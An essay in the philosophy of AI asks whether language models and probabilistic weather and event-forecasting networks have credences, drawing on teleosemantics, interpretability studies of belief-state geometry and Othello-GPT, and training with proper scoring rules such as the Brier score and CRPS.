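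Teleosemantics offers a way to avoid this problem. It holds that what a state represents depends on the conditions in which it acquired its function. On Millikan's account, a frog's burst of neural firing is still about food when an experimenter triggers it with an inedible pellet. By the same reasoning, a token probability is still about what comes next in the kind of writing the model learned from, even when no writer is producing the text. A probability of 0.3 for "visible" is then an error, because the word comes next 80 per cent of the time in such writing.

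The token reading can explain how the numbers go wrong, but it may leave out part of what we normally mean by a credence. Keeling and Street consider whether talk of a model's credences is only shorthand for its token probabilities. They think this would be plausible if researchers ascribed credences only in propositions of the form "this token follows that sequence". In practice, researchers ascribe credences about who directed a film, so the shorthand reading fails. A defender of token credences therefore needs "credence" to mean something more than "probability". It would if some part of the system used the number as a degree of confidence, but the training loss doesn't require this.

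### From "yes" to a proposition

Researchers often treat the probability a model assigns to a one-word answer, such as "Yes" after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?", as the model's credence in a proposition. Keeling and Street look for a principle that would justify doing so, but each one they try leads to another difficulty.

Suppose that the model's probabilities after the question are as follows.

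| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| Other ways of agreeing, such as "sure" | 0.15 |
| "No" and its equivalents | 0.15 |
| "Probably" | 0.12 |
| Irrelevant tokens, such as "triangle" | 0.08 |

The probability of "Yes" alone is too low, because "sure" and "absolutely" also affirm the proposition. Adding their probabilities gives 0.65. But the same method gives a credence of 0.15 in the negation, so the two credences add up to only 0.80. The missing 0.20 went to words that neither affirm nor deny anything, so it doesn't reflect a loss of confidence.

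The obvious fix is to divide the probability of agreement by the total for agreement and disagreement, which gives 0.65/0.80, or about 0.81. Hofweber and his co-authors propose defining a model's credence as this ratio, with "Is it the case that p?" as the question, and call the definition the Minimal Assent Connection. Keeling and Street object that it leaves out the answer "probably". Unlike an irrelevant word such as "triangle", "probably" expresses an attitude to the proposition, so they argue that it is arbitrary to count "yes" for its meaning but ignore the meaning of "probably".

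Hofweber and colleagues leave out hedged answers so that they can test whether a model says "I am certain" only when its credence is high. They could not test this if such answers were already used to calculate the credence. Keeping the two measurements separate is sensible, but it can hide a large difference between models. Suppose one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 and "no" 0.10, while another gives "yes" 0.09, "no" 0.01 and "probably" 0.90. The ratio assigns both a credence of 0.9, although the second hedges 90% of the time.

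Including the hedges raises another problem, since each involves two numbers. The model gives the word "probably" a probability of 0.12, but the word itself expresses a degree of confidence, perhaps 0.7 or 0.8. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the two scales. The result also depends on how the question is worded. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" mean the same thing, but models can give different probabilities after them, and there is no reason to prefer either wording. This is not a defect in a text predictor, which is supposed to match the answers people get, and those may vary with the wording.

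A better formula would not be enough, as the popular falsehood shows. Even if every answer were a plain "yes" or "no" and every wording gave the same result, a base model would give "yes" a probability of 0.8 when 80 per cent of the people who answered in its corpus had said yes. The formula would then measure how often writers agree with the claim.

A token's probability also depends on the temperature that the user sets. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "mat", "chair" and "train", the probability of "mat" is 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.67 at 1 and 0.51 at 2. If the model has credences, its weights presumably fix them, so changing the temperature wouldn't change them. Sampling methods can also distort the evidence that a model's output gives about its credences. In top-p sampling, the program draws only from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose total probability passes a threshold.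 With a threshold of 0.6 and a temperature of 1, the model would write "mat" every time, although the probability of "mat" is 0.67.

Keeling and Street answer that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is not arbitrary, because the training algorithm repeatedly corrected the probabilities at that temperature in response to the model's errors. They recommend a threshold of 1 for top-p sampling because it leaves those probabilities unchanged. Their reason for choosing the training temperature is a good one, and it fits the learning accounts of function. If developers had trained a model at a temperature of 2, gradient descent would have fitted its probabilities at 2 to the text, and those probabilities would have the relevant history.

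But the same reason favours the token reading, because training corrected, at a temperature of 1, the model's estimate of which token comes next. Keeling and Street accept that avoiding distortion isn't enough, and that researchers also need to explain why a credence about Fincher would reliably show up in the distribution of answers. Keeling and Street find no such explanation so far.

### What selection scores and what it produces

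Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet human beliefs can aim at truth. Similarly, a network's states may do more than fit text, even if the network was trained only to predict text.

This has some force as a reply to Hofweber and his co-authors. They infer the only standard that a model's internal states can have from what the whole model is supposed to do. A parallel argument would show that people have no beliefs, since human brains evolved because they helped people reproduce, and a false belief that helped would meet that standard. That argument must be wrong. Kidneys also helped people reproduce, but they did so by filtering blood, and a kidney that fails to filter blood is defective by that more specific standard. Similarly, Papineau's eagle alarm is false when a cloud triggers it, even if an easily triggered alarm is useful. So a state can have truth as its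 standard even when it has that standard because of something else, such as its contribution to reproduction.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also reject the objection that language models don't represent the world because developers trained them only to predict the next word. They grant that this training puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth. They ask instead whether the model ends up representing the world as a means of predicting text, and they think there is quite strong evidence that models do. They argue that training is the kind of selection that teleosemantic theories require. They leave open whether models have beliefs and desires, because that also depends on what models are disposed to do.

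Their claim is about a model's activations, where the comparison with evolution is most helpful. If a network predicts text by first working out what is true, an activation that carries the truth could help reduce log loss, as a belief about a cliff helped our ancestors survive. But training scores the token probability itself, so its counterpart in evolution is closer to the number of surviving children than to the belief about the cliff. In the case of the wall, a network might have an internal state that correctly represents the wall as invisible and still give "visible" 0.8, because it also represents what people write. Similarly, the quiz show contestant gives an answer she knows is false.

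The comparison also has a limit, even for internal states. Our ancestors' success depended on how the world was. Someone with a false belief about where a cliff ended could fall off it, however many people shared the belief. People also correct their beliefs during their lives, as when a child reaches for a cup, misses and looks again. A base model's training never tests its picture of the world independently of what people wrote. This may make little difference where writers are reliable, but if they share a mistake, training favours a state that represents the truth only if that state also helps to predict the mistake.

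Training does therefore give token probabilities a standard of accuracy, as their defender claims. If a word follows a context 80 per cent of the time in the relevant kind of writing, a model that gives it 0.3 has made an error, whether or not anyone relies on the number. But the standard is how often the word follows the context, and Hofweber and his co-authors are right that this is different from truth about what the writing describes. A base model that gives "visible" 0.8 is doing what it was trained to do, and that is no reason to think it is 80 per cent confident that the wall can be seen from the Moon.

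## The internal states of text predictors

Even if the function of a base model's token probabilities is only to match text, its activations might have a different function. If an activation improves next-token prediction by tracking something the text reflects, such as the positions of the discs in a recorded board game, training may have given it the function of tracking that thing. Its function might even include doing so with confidence that fits the evidence, in which case the activation would be much closer to a credence than a token probability is.

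Nobody can say exactly how confident a model should be when it predicts ordinary text, so some researchers have trained small networks on sequences from artificial sources, for which they can calculate the right degree of confidence.

### What an ideal observer would believe

A hypothetical machine writes 0, then 1, then 0 or 1 at random, and then starts again. An observer who joins partway through sees the digits but not the machine's hidden state, which is the step it will take next. If she has seen "01", the machine must be about to write its random digit. If she has seen "10", it is equally likely to be about to write its fixed 0 or its fixed 1. Either way, the next digit has a 50 per cent chance of being 0. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 if she has seen "01", and has only a 25 per cent chance of being 0 if she has seen "10".

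Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use this machine to show why good prediction requires more than a probability for the next token. An observer who remembered only the 50 per cent would predict the following digit badly. She needs a probability for each of the machine's hidden states, and Shai and colleagues call this set of probabilities a belief state. This is a technical term, and it doesn't settle whether a network with a belief state believes anything.

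Bayes' theorem tells the observer how to update. Let $b_i$ be her probability that the machine is in state $i$, and let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the chance that a machine in state $i$ writes the token $x$ and moves to state $j$. After she sees $x$, her new probability for state $j$ is

$$b'_j=\frac{\sum_i b_i\,T^{(x)}_{ij}}{\sum_i\sum_k b_i\,T^{(x)}_{ik}} .$$

The source in the first experiment, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three letters. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then writes the letter that belongs to its new state with probability 0.85, and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. An observer who starts with no information and sees "A" gives the three states probabilities of 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If "B" comes next, these become 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. She is still far from sure that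 the source is in the second state, because it rarely changes state and sometimes writes a letter that belongs to another state.

### Reading the probabilities off the activations

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter of Mess3 sequences, without showing it the hidden states. They then tried to compute each of the ideal observer's probabilities as a weighted sum of the 64 activations at the end of the network's last layer, using the same weights for every sequence. The best weights gave a mean squared error of about 0.0004, on probabilities that run from 0 to 1. Plotted as points in a triangle, the ideal observer's beliefs form a fractal, and the weighted sums reproduced this pattern.

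Regression can find patterns that aren't there, so the researchers ran two checks. A formula fitted to a fifth of the data worked about as well on the rest. When they shuffled the ideal probabilities among the sequences, the regression fit much worse.

Mess3 has a weakness as a test, because a network that represented only the next-letter probabilities would have passed. Mess3's belief states carry the same information as those probabilities. For example, the chance that the next letter is "A" is always $0.114+0.659\,b_A$, where $b_A$ is the probability of the state that "A" belongs to.

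The second source removes this ambiguity. It writes two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. An ideal observer of this source can be in 36 different belief states, many of which give the next bit the same probability. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of these states. These distances closely followed those between the ideal beliefs, with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. They followed the distances between next-bit predictions much less closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.31. The researchers had to combine the activations of all the layers to read off the beliefs. The last layer alone was not enough, which makes sense because its output only has to predict the next bit.

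A network trained to predict one token at a time can represent distinctions that make no difference to that token. If they matter for a later token, losing them would raise the loss. A theorem shows that a recurrent network, which reads a text by updating a single running state, must keep all such distinctions to predict as well as possible. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so for transformers Shai and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis that their results support.

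Training on log loss can also affect how much probability a network gives each hidden state, not just which state gets the most. After "AB", the true chances of the next letter in Mess3 are 0.35 for "A", 0.50 for "B" and 0.15 for "C". A network that computes its output from accurate probabilities for the hidden states has an expected loss of 1.00. If it instead gives the second state 0.90 and the others 0.05 each, its expected loss rises to 1.13, although the second state is the most likely one in both cases. Training therefore favors correcting an overconfident inner state, provided that the network's output depends on it.

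### From information to use

That proviso matters because a researcher may read information off a network that the network doesn't use. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they showed only that the belief states were present. They also mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the three-bit source perfectly even though no linear formula recovers the belief states from it, so perfect prediction doesn't require the format that training produced.

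*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines the mechanism in a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3. Bayes' theorem works through a sequence step by step, but a transformer's attention mechanism handles all the earlier tokens at once. In this network, each earlier token added its own correction to the probabilities of the hidden states, and the corrections shrank with distance. The sum differed predictably from the ideal beliefs, and the next part of the network turned it into something close to them. In teleosemantic terms, these two parts begin to look like a producer and a consumer inside the network.

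Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, moved from toy networks to six freely available language models. They prompted each model with sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden machines, 30 of which they had designed for the study, without changing the model's weights. A linear formula applied to the activations at the best layer recovered the ideal beliefs with an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of machines, the activations gave a better estimate of the beliefs than the true next-letter probabilities did.

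The researchers then replaced the pattern that stood for the current belief with the pattern for a different one. Doing this in the last third of the layers shifted the model's predictions towards those the new belief implies. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. However, every belief state contains a prediction of the next letter, and Balcells and colleagues accept that this part alone might have caused the shift. It remains open whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions.

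These models were trained before most of the machines were built, so their training never rewarded them for tracking those machines. Their states could still derive a function from the mechanism that produced them. In Millikan's example, a chameleon's skin may turn a shade no chameleon has had before, but that shade still has the function of matching the background because the mechanism that produced it does. Similarly, if training on text selected a general ability to infer what is producing a sequence, the state this ability produces for a new sequence has the function of matching that sequence's source.

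### The board behind the moves

The best-known evidence that text predictors represent something beyond text comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a single move can flip many of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, known as Othello-GPT, on lists of moves alone, with no information about the rules or the board. It still learned to predict legal moves, and probes could recover the position of the discs from its activations.

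As Coelho Mollo and Millière recount, Neel Nanda and colleagues then found directions in the activations that mark each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the current player's point of view. When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" inside the network, its predictions changed to fit the altered board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the later research as a two-step account in which the network updates its representation of the board, then uses it to compute which moves are legal.

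Evidence that a network encodes information does not establish that the network uses it. Another follow-up, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), found that even a one-layer network encodes the board in a form that a linear probe can read, but that only deeper networks use this information to predict. If training keeps states because of what they contribute, the same encoding could have a function in a deep network but not in a shallow one.

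However, Othello-GPT provides no evidence of credences, because the moves so far determine the position of every disc and an ideal observer would be certain of every square. An ideal observer of the hidden machines, by contrast, has to be unsure by the right amount.

### The argument from compression

Coelho Mollo and Millière take Othello-GPT as their main example of how text prediction alone could give a network functions that involve the world. Its board representation arose because it helped the network predict legal moves in many games, so they conclude that the representation acquired the function of carrying information about the board. The representation is accurate if the discs are where it places them.

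They support this with a general argument about efficiency. People can express the same state of the world in many ways, so a network can store less by representing the state once instead of memorising the sentences. Suppose a corpus gives the capitals of 100 countries, each in 20 different wordings. Memorising every sentence would take 2,000 associations, but storing 100 capitals and 20 wordings would take 120. Because low log loss amounts to good compression of the text, training should favour states that track the causes of the text.

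Coelho Mollo and Millière make this claim only for limited domains such as games, which have fixed pieces and strict rules about moves. They add that a network trained only on text would gain no further functions by happening to have the same weights as a network that people had also tuned for factual accuracy.

I think the argument from compression works better for Othello than for capitals. The rules of Othello connect every recorded move to the actual board. With capitals, a network could avoid as many separate associations by storing the city that writers name as by storing the actual capital. If most writers name the wrong city, storing that city is also more useful for predicting what they write.

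### Which cause was the state selected to track?

Like the frog's burst of neural firing, the belief state of a network trained on a hidden machine's output correlates with several things: the next token, the rest of the sequence and the machine's state. The three-bit source shows that the next token alone cannot explain what the network represents. It is much harder to tell whether the network represents the rest of the sequence or the machine's state.

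Infinitely many different machines can produce the same sequences with the same probabilities. Log loss depends only on the sequences, so it can't favour a network that represents one of these machines over a network that represents another. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) used sequences that no machine with a finite number of ordinary hidden states could produce. Compact models that use or extend the mathematics of quantum theory can produce them, and the activations of the trained networks, which were ordinary software, matched the states of those models. In each case, a point in the pattern of activations corresponded to a probability distribution over all possible continuations.

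This suggests a deflationary reading, on which a belief state only summarizes what the text so far reveals about the text to come. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, defends a related view of language models. It argues that they have difficulty meeting the requirement of a suitable selection history, and concludes that the activations of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics. On this view, later tuning redirects the activations towards human beliefs, as expressed in text and human labels, rather than towards the world itself.

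If "co-occurrence statistics" means how often pairs of tokens appear together, the three-bit source is a counterexample, because no two of its bits are correlated and the network had to learn a pattern among all three. In a broader sense, the term covers every regularity in which tokens occur together, so it fits any successful text predictor. But a statistic describes many sequences at once, whereas an activation changes from token to token. The 0.59 after "AB", for example, concerns the point this particular sequence has reached. The weights are a better candidate for storing the statistics, which the activations apply to the current sequence.

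Nicholas Shea's theory somewhat supports the reading on which the network's internal state is about the machine, because the network's success at predicting Mess3 depends on its internal probabilities fitting the machine's hidden state. That hidden state determines the odds of the upcoming letters, so a defender of the deflationary reading can reply that matching those odds is enough to explain the network's success. I doubt that the choice between the two readings matters much for a machine that only writes letters.

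It does matter for human writing, because the text has a long chain of causes. Whoever wrote "visible" about the Great Wall did so because she believed it, and her belief may have come from a schoolbook rather than from the wall. The nearest thing to a hidden state is the writer, including what she knows and what she is trying to do. If the Mess3 result carried over to a network trained on human writing, the network would have a graded state about something beyond the text, but that state would be about the writer's opinion.

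The facts behind a writer's opinions help a model predict text when the text also records what happened. Suppose a diarist writes every morning that he is almost certain it will stay dry, and also notes the barometer. On 70 per cent of the days when the barometer is falling, his evening entry reports rain. On those days, a model that adopts his confidence and gives rain a probability of 0.1 has an expected log loss of 1.64 on the evening report. One that uses the barometer and gives rain 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.61. Here log loss on text favours a state that follows the weather over one that follows the writer's expectations. It does so only through the diarist's reports, and if he regularly lied in the evening, training would fit the model to his lies. But corpora contain many match reports, laboratory notes and ships' logs in which events surprised the people who wrote about them.

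### False pictures that predict well

Hofweber and colleagues hold that a base model's picture of the world is only a means of fitting text, so its being false is not a defect. Their argument is strong where a false picture predicts the text as well as a true one. It is much weaker for the hidden machines, because getting the hidden state wrong usually makes some later prediction worse. They could reply that the error is then a defect only because it harms the fit, but the comparison with kidneys answers that reply too.

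A recent experiment provides something like the false but simple picture they have in mind. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five hidden sources side by side and merged their outputs into single tokens, so nothing in a token showed that it had parts. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 numbers, but five separate sets of beliefs take only 10 and lose nothing if the sources are independent. About 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the trained network's activations, although the network had room for many more.

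The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are random, so her beliefs about the five sources become linked, because a genuine token is informative about all of them and a random one about none. If she keeps a separate belief about each source, she loses part of the evidence. Early in training, the networks still represented the beliefs separately, which made their predictions less accurate. They later moved to a richer representation when there was a lot of noise, but kept the simple one when there was only a little.

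So what a network represents depends both on the loss and on how easily it can learn a format. This complicates the claim that training selected a state for its accuracy. The simple format fitted the sequences less well than the richer one would have, so it was a flaw by the standard of text prediction too. It persisted where correcting it would have brought little benefit, much as a frog's tendency to snap at dust can persist under natural selection.

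### Resemblance and exploitation

Some philosophers try to ground content in resemblance, which might avoid part of the difficulty about causes. On this view, a map represents a city because distances on the map mirror distances in the city. Researchers have found similar patterns in language models. In one study, the more alike two colours were, the more alike the activations for their names tended to be. Williams (2025) warns in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that such patterns are easy to find. The distances between states in a frog's brain might happen to mirror the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but we wouldn't say that the frog represents those asteroids.

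Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the resemblance. Its processing must be sensitive to the internal pattern, and its success must depend on how well that pattern mirrors what it supposedly represents. Jack Merullo and colleagues found some evidence of sensitivity when adding a certain set of numbers to a model's activations turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". The same addition often turned "China" into "Beijing". In 37 per cent of cases it had no effect.

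Success is harder to establish, because it depends on what the system's task is. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. A model that kept answering "Warsaw" would fail at naming capitals but succeed at predicting what people write. Williams argues, following Shea, that training history determines what a system's task is, so a base model that answers "Warsaw" still succeeds.

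Williams leaves open the possibility that a base model may represent more than text. It could work out a country's true capital as a step towards predicting the probable word, then adjust its answer for writers who know little geography. He proposes testing this with countries that people mention most often alongside a city other than the capital, such as Australia with Sydney or Nigeria with Lagos. Researchers could shift a model's activations towards the pattern of real capitals, or towards the pattern of words that usually occur together, and see which change improves its predictions more. If the shift towards real capitals helps more, the model was exploiting a resemblance between its activations and the world.

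The closest existing experiment that Williams discusses is by Yida Chen and colleagues, who pushed two models' activations for city names away from the cities' true coordinates. The models then became worse at identifying which country a city is in. But Chen and colleagues scored the answers against geography, although the models were trained only to predict text. They also did not test a rival pattern based on word statistics. Their result is compatible with both explanations.

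Even a clear result in favour of real capitals would show only that a base model has states that are true or false about the world. To show that it has something like credences, researchers would also need to find that the strength of a state varies with the evidence and that later processing depends on this strength. They could check that for Mess3 because Bayes' theorem gives the right answer after every letter, but nobody has a comparable calculation of how confident a reader of the whole internet should be that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

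## Networks scored on events in the world

Training on text rewards a network for getting the facts right only as far as writers report them. Developers can remove that limit by applying a proper scoring rule to the network's predictions of events, such as tomorrow's temperature or the result of an election, instead of its predictions of the next word. If it rains on 70 per cent of the days that the network cannot distinguish from one another, training favours a probability of 0.7, whatever anyone has written about the weather. Developers have trained both weather models and language models this way.

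### From a yes-or-no event to a temperature

The Brier score applies to yes-or-no events, but a temperature can take any value. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) handles this by treating a forecast of a quantity as many yes-or-no forecasts, one for each threshold. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that the temperature will be at most $x$, and let $y$ be the temperature that occurs. Then

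$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1[y\le x]\big)^2\,dx ,$$

where $\mathbf 1[y\le x]$ is 1 if the temperature was at most $x$ and 0 if it was higher. The squared term is the Brier score for one threshold, and the integral adds up these scores over all thresholds. Because the Brier score is strictly proper at each threshold, the expected total is lowest when the whole distribution is right.

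Many weather models don't output $F$ directly. They produce an ensemble, which is a set of separate forecasts called members, and the share of members with rain serves as the probability of rain. For members $x_1,\dots,x_M$ the integral equals

$$\frac1M\sum_j|x_j-y|-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_j\sum_k|x_j-x_k| .$$

Suppose two members predict 18 and 22 degrees and the temperature turns out to be 21. Their average absolute error is 2 and the credit for their spread is 1, so the CRPS is 2 − 1 = 1. Absolute error alone would pull all the members towards the same value, and the credit for spread offsets that.

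### A weather model trained on the score

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) built a network of this kind, which Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) describe in *AIFS-CRPS*. It takes in two recent states of the atmosphere, six hours apart, and random noise, and predicts the state six hours ahead. It repeats this step, using its own predictions as input, until the forecast covers 15 days. Different noise produces a different forecast, called a member. During training, the algorithm starts several members from the same state, scores them against the weather in ECMWF's records, and adjusts the weights to lower the penalty.

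Earlier networks made a single forecast and minimised its squared error. If a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a city, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error puts half a storm in each place, so these networks produced blurred forecasts. A member of the new ensemble can put the whole storm in the north because other members can put it in the south.

The higher-resolution version trains with only two members at a time, and with so few the plain CRPS rewards the wrong odds. Suppose it rains on 70 per cent of days of a certain kind, and each member independently shows rain with probability $p$. Counting rain as 1 and dry weather as 0, the expected penalty is

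$$0.7-0.4p-\tfrac12p(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p=0.9$. A "fair" version of the score doubles the credit for spread when there are two members, and this moves the lowest point to 0.7. But if one of the two members is exactly right, the fair version gives no penalty however wrong the other is. Lang and colleagues therefore use a mixture of 95 per cent fair and 5 per cent plain CRPS. In the rain example its lowest point is 0.705, so the rule is very nearly proper.

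In a comparison covering February to September 2024, the network scored 5 to 20 per cent better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, which works on a much finer grid, for most upper-air variables, but could score worse at the highest levels. ECMWF (2025) put the system into operation as AIFS ENS on 1 July 2025, alongside the physics-based ensemble. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, report gains of up to 25 per cent, although the physics-based ensemble still forecast wind speed near the ground better. A second version (ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*) replaced the first on 12 May 2026 and makes 51 forecasts four times a day. Its loss, which Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025) set out in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, also scores large and small weather patterns separately.

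The first version's members often differed from one another by more than its typical error, so its forecasts were underconfident. Lang and Magnusson think the likely cause is that, in operation, ECMWF starts the members from states it has varied to suit the physics-based ensemble, whereas in training they all started from the same state. If that is right, the network falls short of the standard it was trained to meet because it runs in conditions that its training did not include.

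### Weather and records of weather

ECMWF states that it used no observations to train the second version. The network learned from analyses, which are estimates of the whole atmosphere made by combining a physics-based model's forecast with measurements. If the analysis is always a degree too warm in some valley, training favours forecasts that are a degree too warm there. The popular falsehood about the Great Wall caused the same problem. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, note that analyses have known biases, particularly for rain and surface temperature, and that forecasts inherit them.

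WeatherNext 3, a Google model also trained on the CRPS, reduces this problem. Its developers score some of its outputs against readings from weather stations, ships and buoys. Rasp and colleagues report that its errors for temperature near the ground are much lower than those of competing global models, even at stations kept out of training. But the model had strong biases in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. The developers corrected this by adding 2,000 imaginary stations for each hour, with readings taken from the analysis. So in the Himalayas, the model is still trained partly on estimated temperatures.

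Thermometers make mistakes too, so someone could object that a network only ever learns to match a record. The same objection would apply to animals. A rat that learns where to find sugar learns from a sweet taste, which saccharin also produces. It matters more whether a network can lower its loss by learning the record's errors. Suppose that 1 per cent of outcomes go into the record the wrong way round, at random. For an event with a 70 per cent chance, the best probability is then

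$$0.7\times0.99+0.3\times0.01=0.696 .$$

Random errors barely move the target, but the falsehood about the Great Wall moved it from nearly 0 to 0.8 because writers repeat that falsehood in predictable contexts. A language model can predict their words by tracking opinion alone, whereas a weather model has to work out what the air will do in order to predict tomorrow's analysis. The standard for the weather model's forecasts is therefore the weather, except where the analysis is systematically biased.

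### Language models that forecast events

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a language model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a betting market whose prices serve as probabilities. For each question, the model received news headlines from before the forecast date, wrote out some reasoning and ended with a probability. Its reward was the negative Brier score of that probability, and the researchers subtracted points for faults such as gibberish. In a later experiment they added 100,000 automatically generated questions.

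Reinforcement learning samples several answers to a question, compares their rewards and makes the better answers more likely. One common method also divides the differences in reward by how much the rewards vary, and this can undo the effect of a proper rule. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening and the model gives two answers, 0.7 and 0.9. The answer 0.9 has the worse expected Brier score. But with only two answers, the division gives the better one +1 and the worse one −1, however large the gap. Since 0.9 comes out ahead whenever the event happens, its average is

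$$0.7\times1-0.3\times1=0.4 ,$$

and training pushes the model towards overconfidence. Turtel and colleagues saw this happen. With the division, 39.3 per cent of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9 per cent without it. Even among strictly proper rules, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) points out, different rules can give different learning signals when the algorithm compares answers in groups. Whether training rewards accurate probabilities therefore depends on how the algorithm uses the score as well as on the formula.

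The researchers tested their best model, which combined seven answers to each question, on 1,265 later questions. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Lower is better in both columns. Always answering 50 per cent would give a Brier score of 0.25.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
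| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model beat o1, which is probably much larger, but the market was clearly better than both.

In that experiment the researchers chose the news for the model. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made searching part of the training. Each evening their system collects questions whose answers should be known the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The model must search the web at least once before it answers, and it receives the same Brier reward a day later. After eight days, three small models had improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration. Over five days of observation, the system discarded about 36 per cent of the questions because no answer was available when it looked for one.

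These models can find betting odds online and might repeat them, but their reward depends on whether the event happens. If bettors put an event at 0.8 and such events happen 70 per cent of the time, a model that answers 0.7 will score better on average than one that copies the odds. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), describes another approach, which rewards a model for matching market prices. Prices give quicker feedback than outcomes, but they include the bettors' mistakes, so a model that learned from them would answer 0.8. The two models' numbers would therefore have different functions, even if the scoring formula were the same.

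Good forecasts don't show which of these histories a model had, if either. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 on one leaderboard as of October 2025, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records). Those questions differ from the Polymarket ones, so the scores aren't comparable with those in the table. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, the forecasting company Mantic says that the most successful tournament systems had used general-purpose models that, to its knowledge, nobody had explicitly trained to forecast.

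### Is a standard of truth enough?

Hofweber and colleagues denied that a base model has beliefs, on the grounds that its internal states are not defective merely for being false. That reason doesn't apply to the forecasting models. If such a model gives 0.9 to events that happen half the time, it does badly by the standard it was trained on, whether or not anyone reads the forecasts. Someone who thinks that having accuracy as its standard of correctness makes a state a credence could say that these models have credences.

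But very simple devices can meet that standard. Imagine a box with a barometer that stores two probabilities of rain, one for falling pressure and one for rising pressure. Each evening it moves the probability it used that day a twentieth of the way towards 1 if it rained, or towards 0 if it did not. This is gradient descent on the Brier score. If rain follows falling pressure 70 per cent of the time, the probability for falling pressure will settle near 0.7. That number gets its function from learning, unlike the figure on a weather station's screen, whose function depends on people's intentions. Even so, it is hard to believe that the box is fairly sure it will rain. A defender could accept that the box has one crude credence, but the number guides no choice and bears on no other question, so it does little of what philosophers introduced credences to do.

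The rival view is that a credence must play a role in a wider psychology. Someone who is 70 per cent confident of rain takes an umbrella if she wants to stay dry, expects the grass to be wet, and becomes less confident when the sky clears. Keeling and Street's mentalists require at least the effect on behaviour, and the box's number has no such effect.

AIFS ENS uses its predictions of rain. In the second version, the network passes soil moisture from one step to the next, so rain at noon can affect the rest of the forecast. But within any one ensemble member, it either rains or stays dry. The probability of 0.7 appears only when somebody counts 35 wet members out of 50. The members run independently, so none of them can use that count, and the people who use it are outside the network.

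Millikan's theory allows a representation's consumers to be outside the system that produces it. The consumers of a honey bee's dance are other bees, and the dance can still be wrong about where the nectar is. By the same reasoning, an ensemble's probability could represent the chance of rain even if only meteorologists use it. However, the dance is a message, and representing the nectar's location does not make it one of the dancer's beliefs. An outside consumer may be enough for representation, but a credence also needs something within the same system that treats it as a degree of confidence. In a simulation by Turtel and colleagues, a separate rule bet on an event whenever the model's probability was above the market price, and against it otherwise. The rule made $52 on bets costing $433. The model did not choose those bets or learn from them, so the profit shows that its forecasts were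 useful to a bettor but does not show whether it had credences.

The researchers' choice of rule doesn't settle whether the model's probabilities function as credences either. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains that a proper rule gives forecasters an incentive to report "their true belief", but a training algorithm can use the same rule on a model that has no beliefs.

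A better candidate for a credence may come earlier in the model's reasoning. To forecast whether a bill will become law, a model might give it a 0.8 chance of passing and a 0.5 chance of being signed if it passes, which makes 0.4 overall. If those figures are right, starting with 0.95 instead of 0.8 would raise the final answer to 0.475 and worsen the expected Brier score by about 0.006. Training could therefore correct the first estimate through its effect on the final answer, even though the reward never scores that estimate directly. This depends on the written steps producing the answer, and the survey warns that rewarding a model on a single outcome can encourage reasoning that merely rationalises the outcome.

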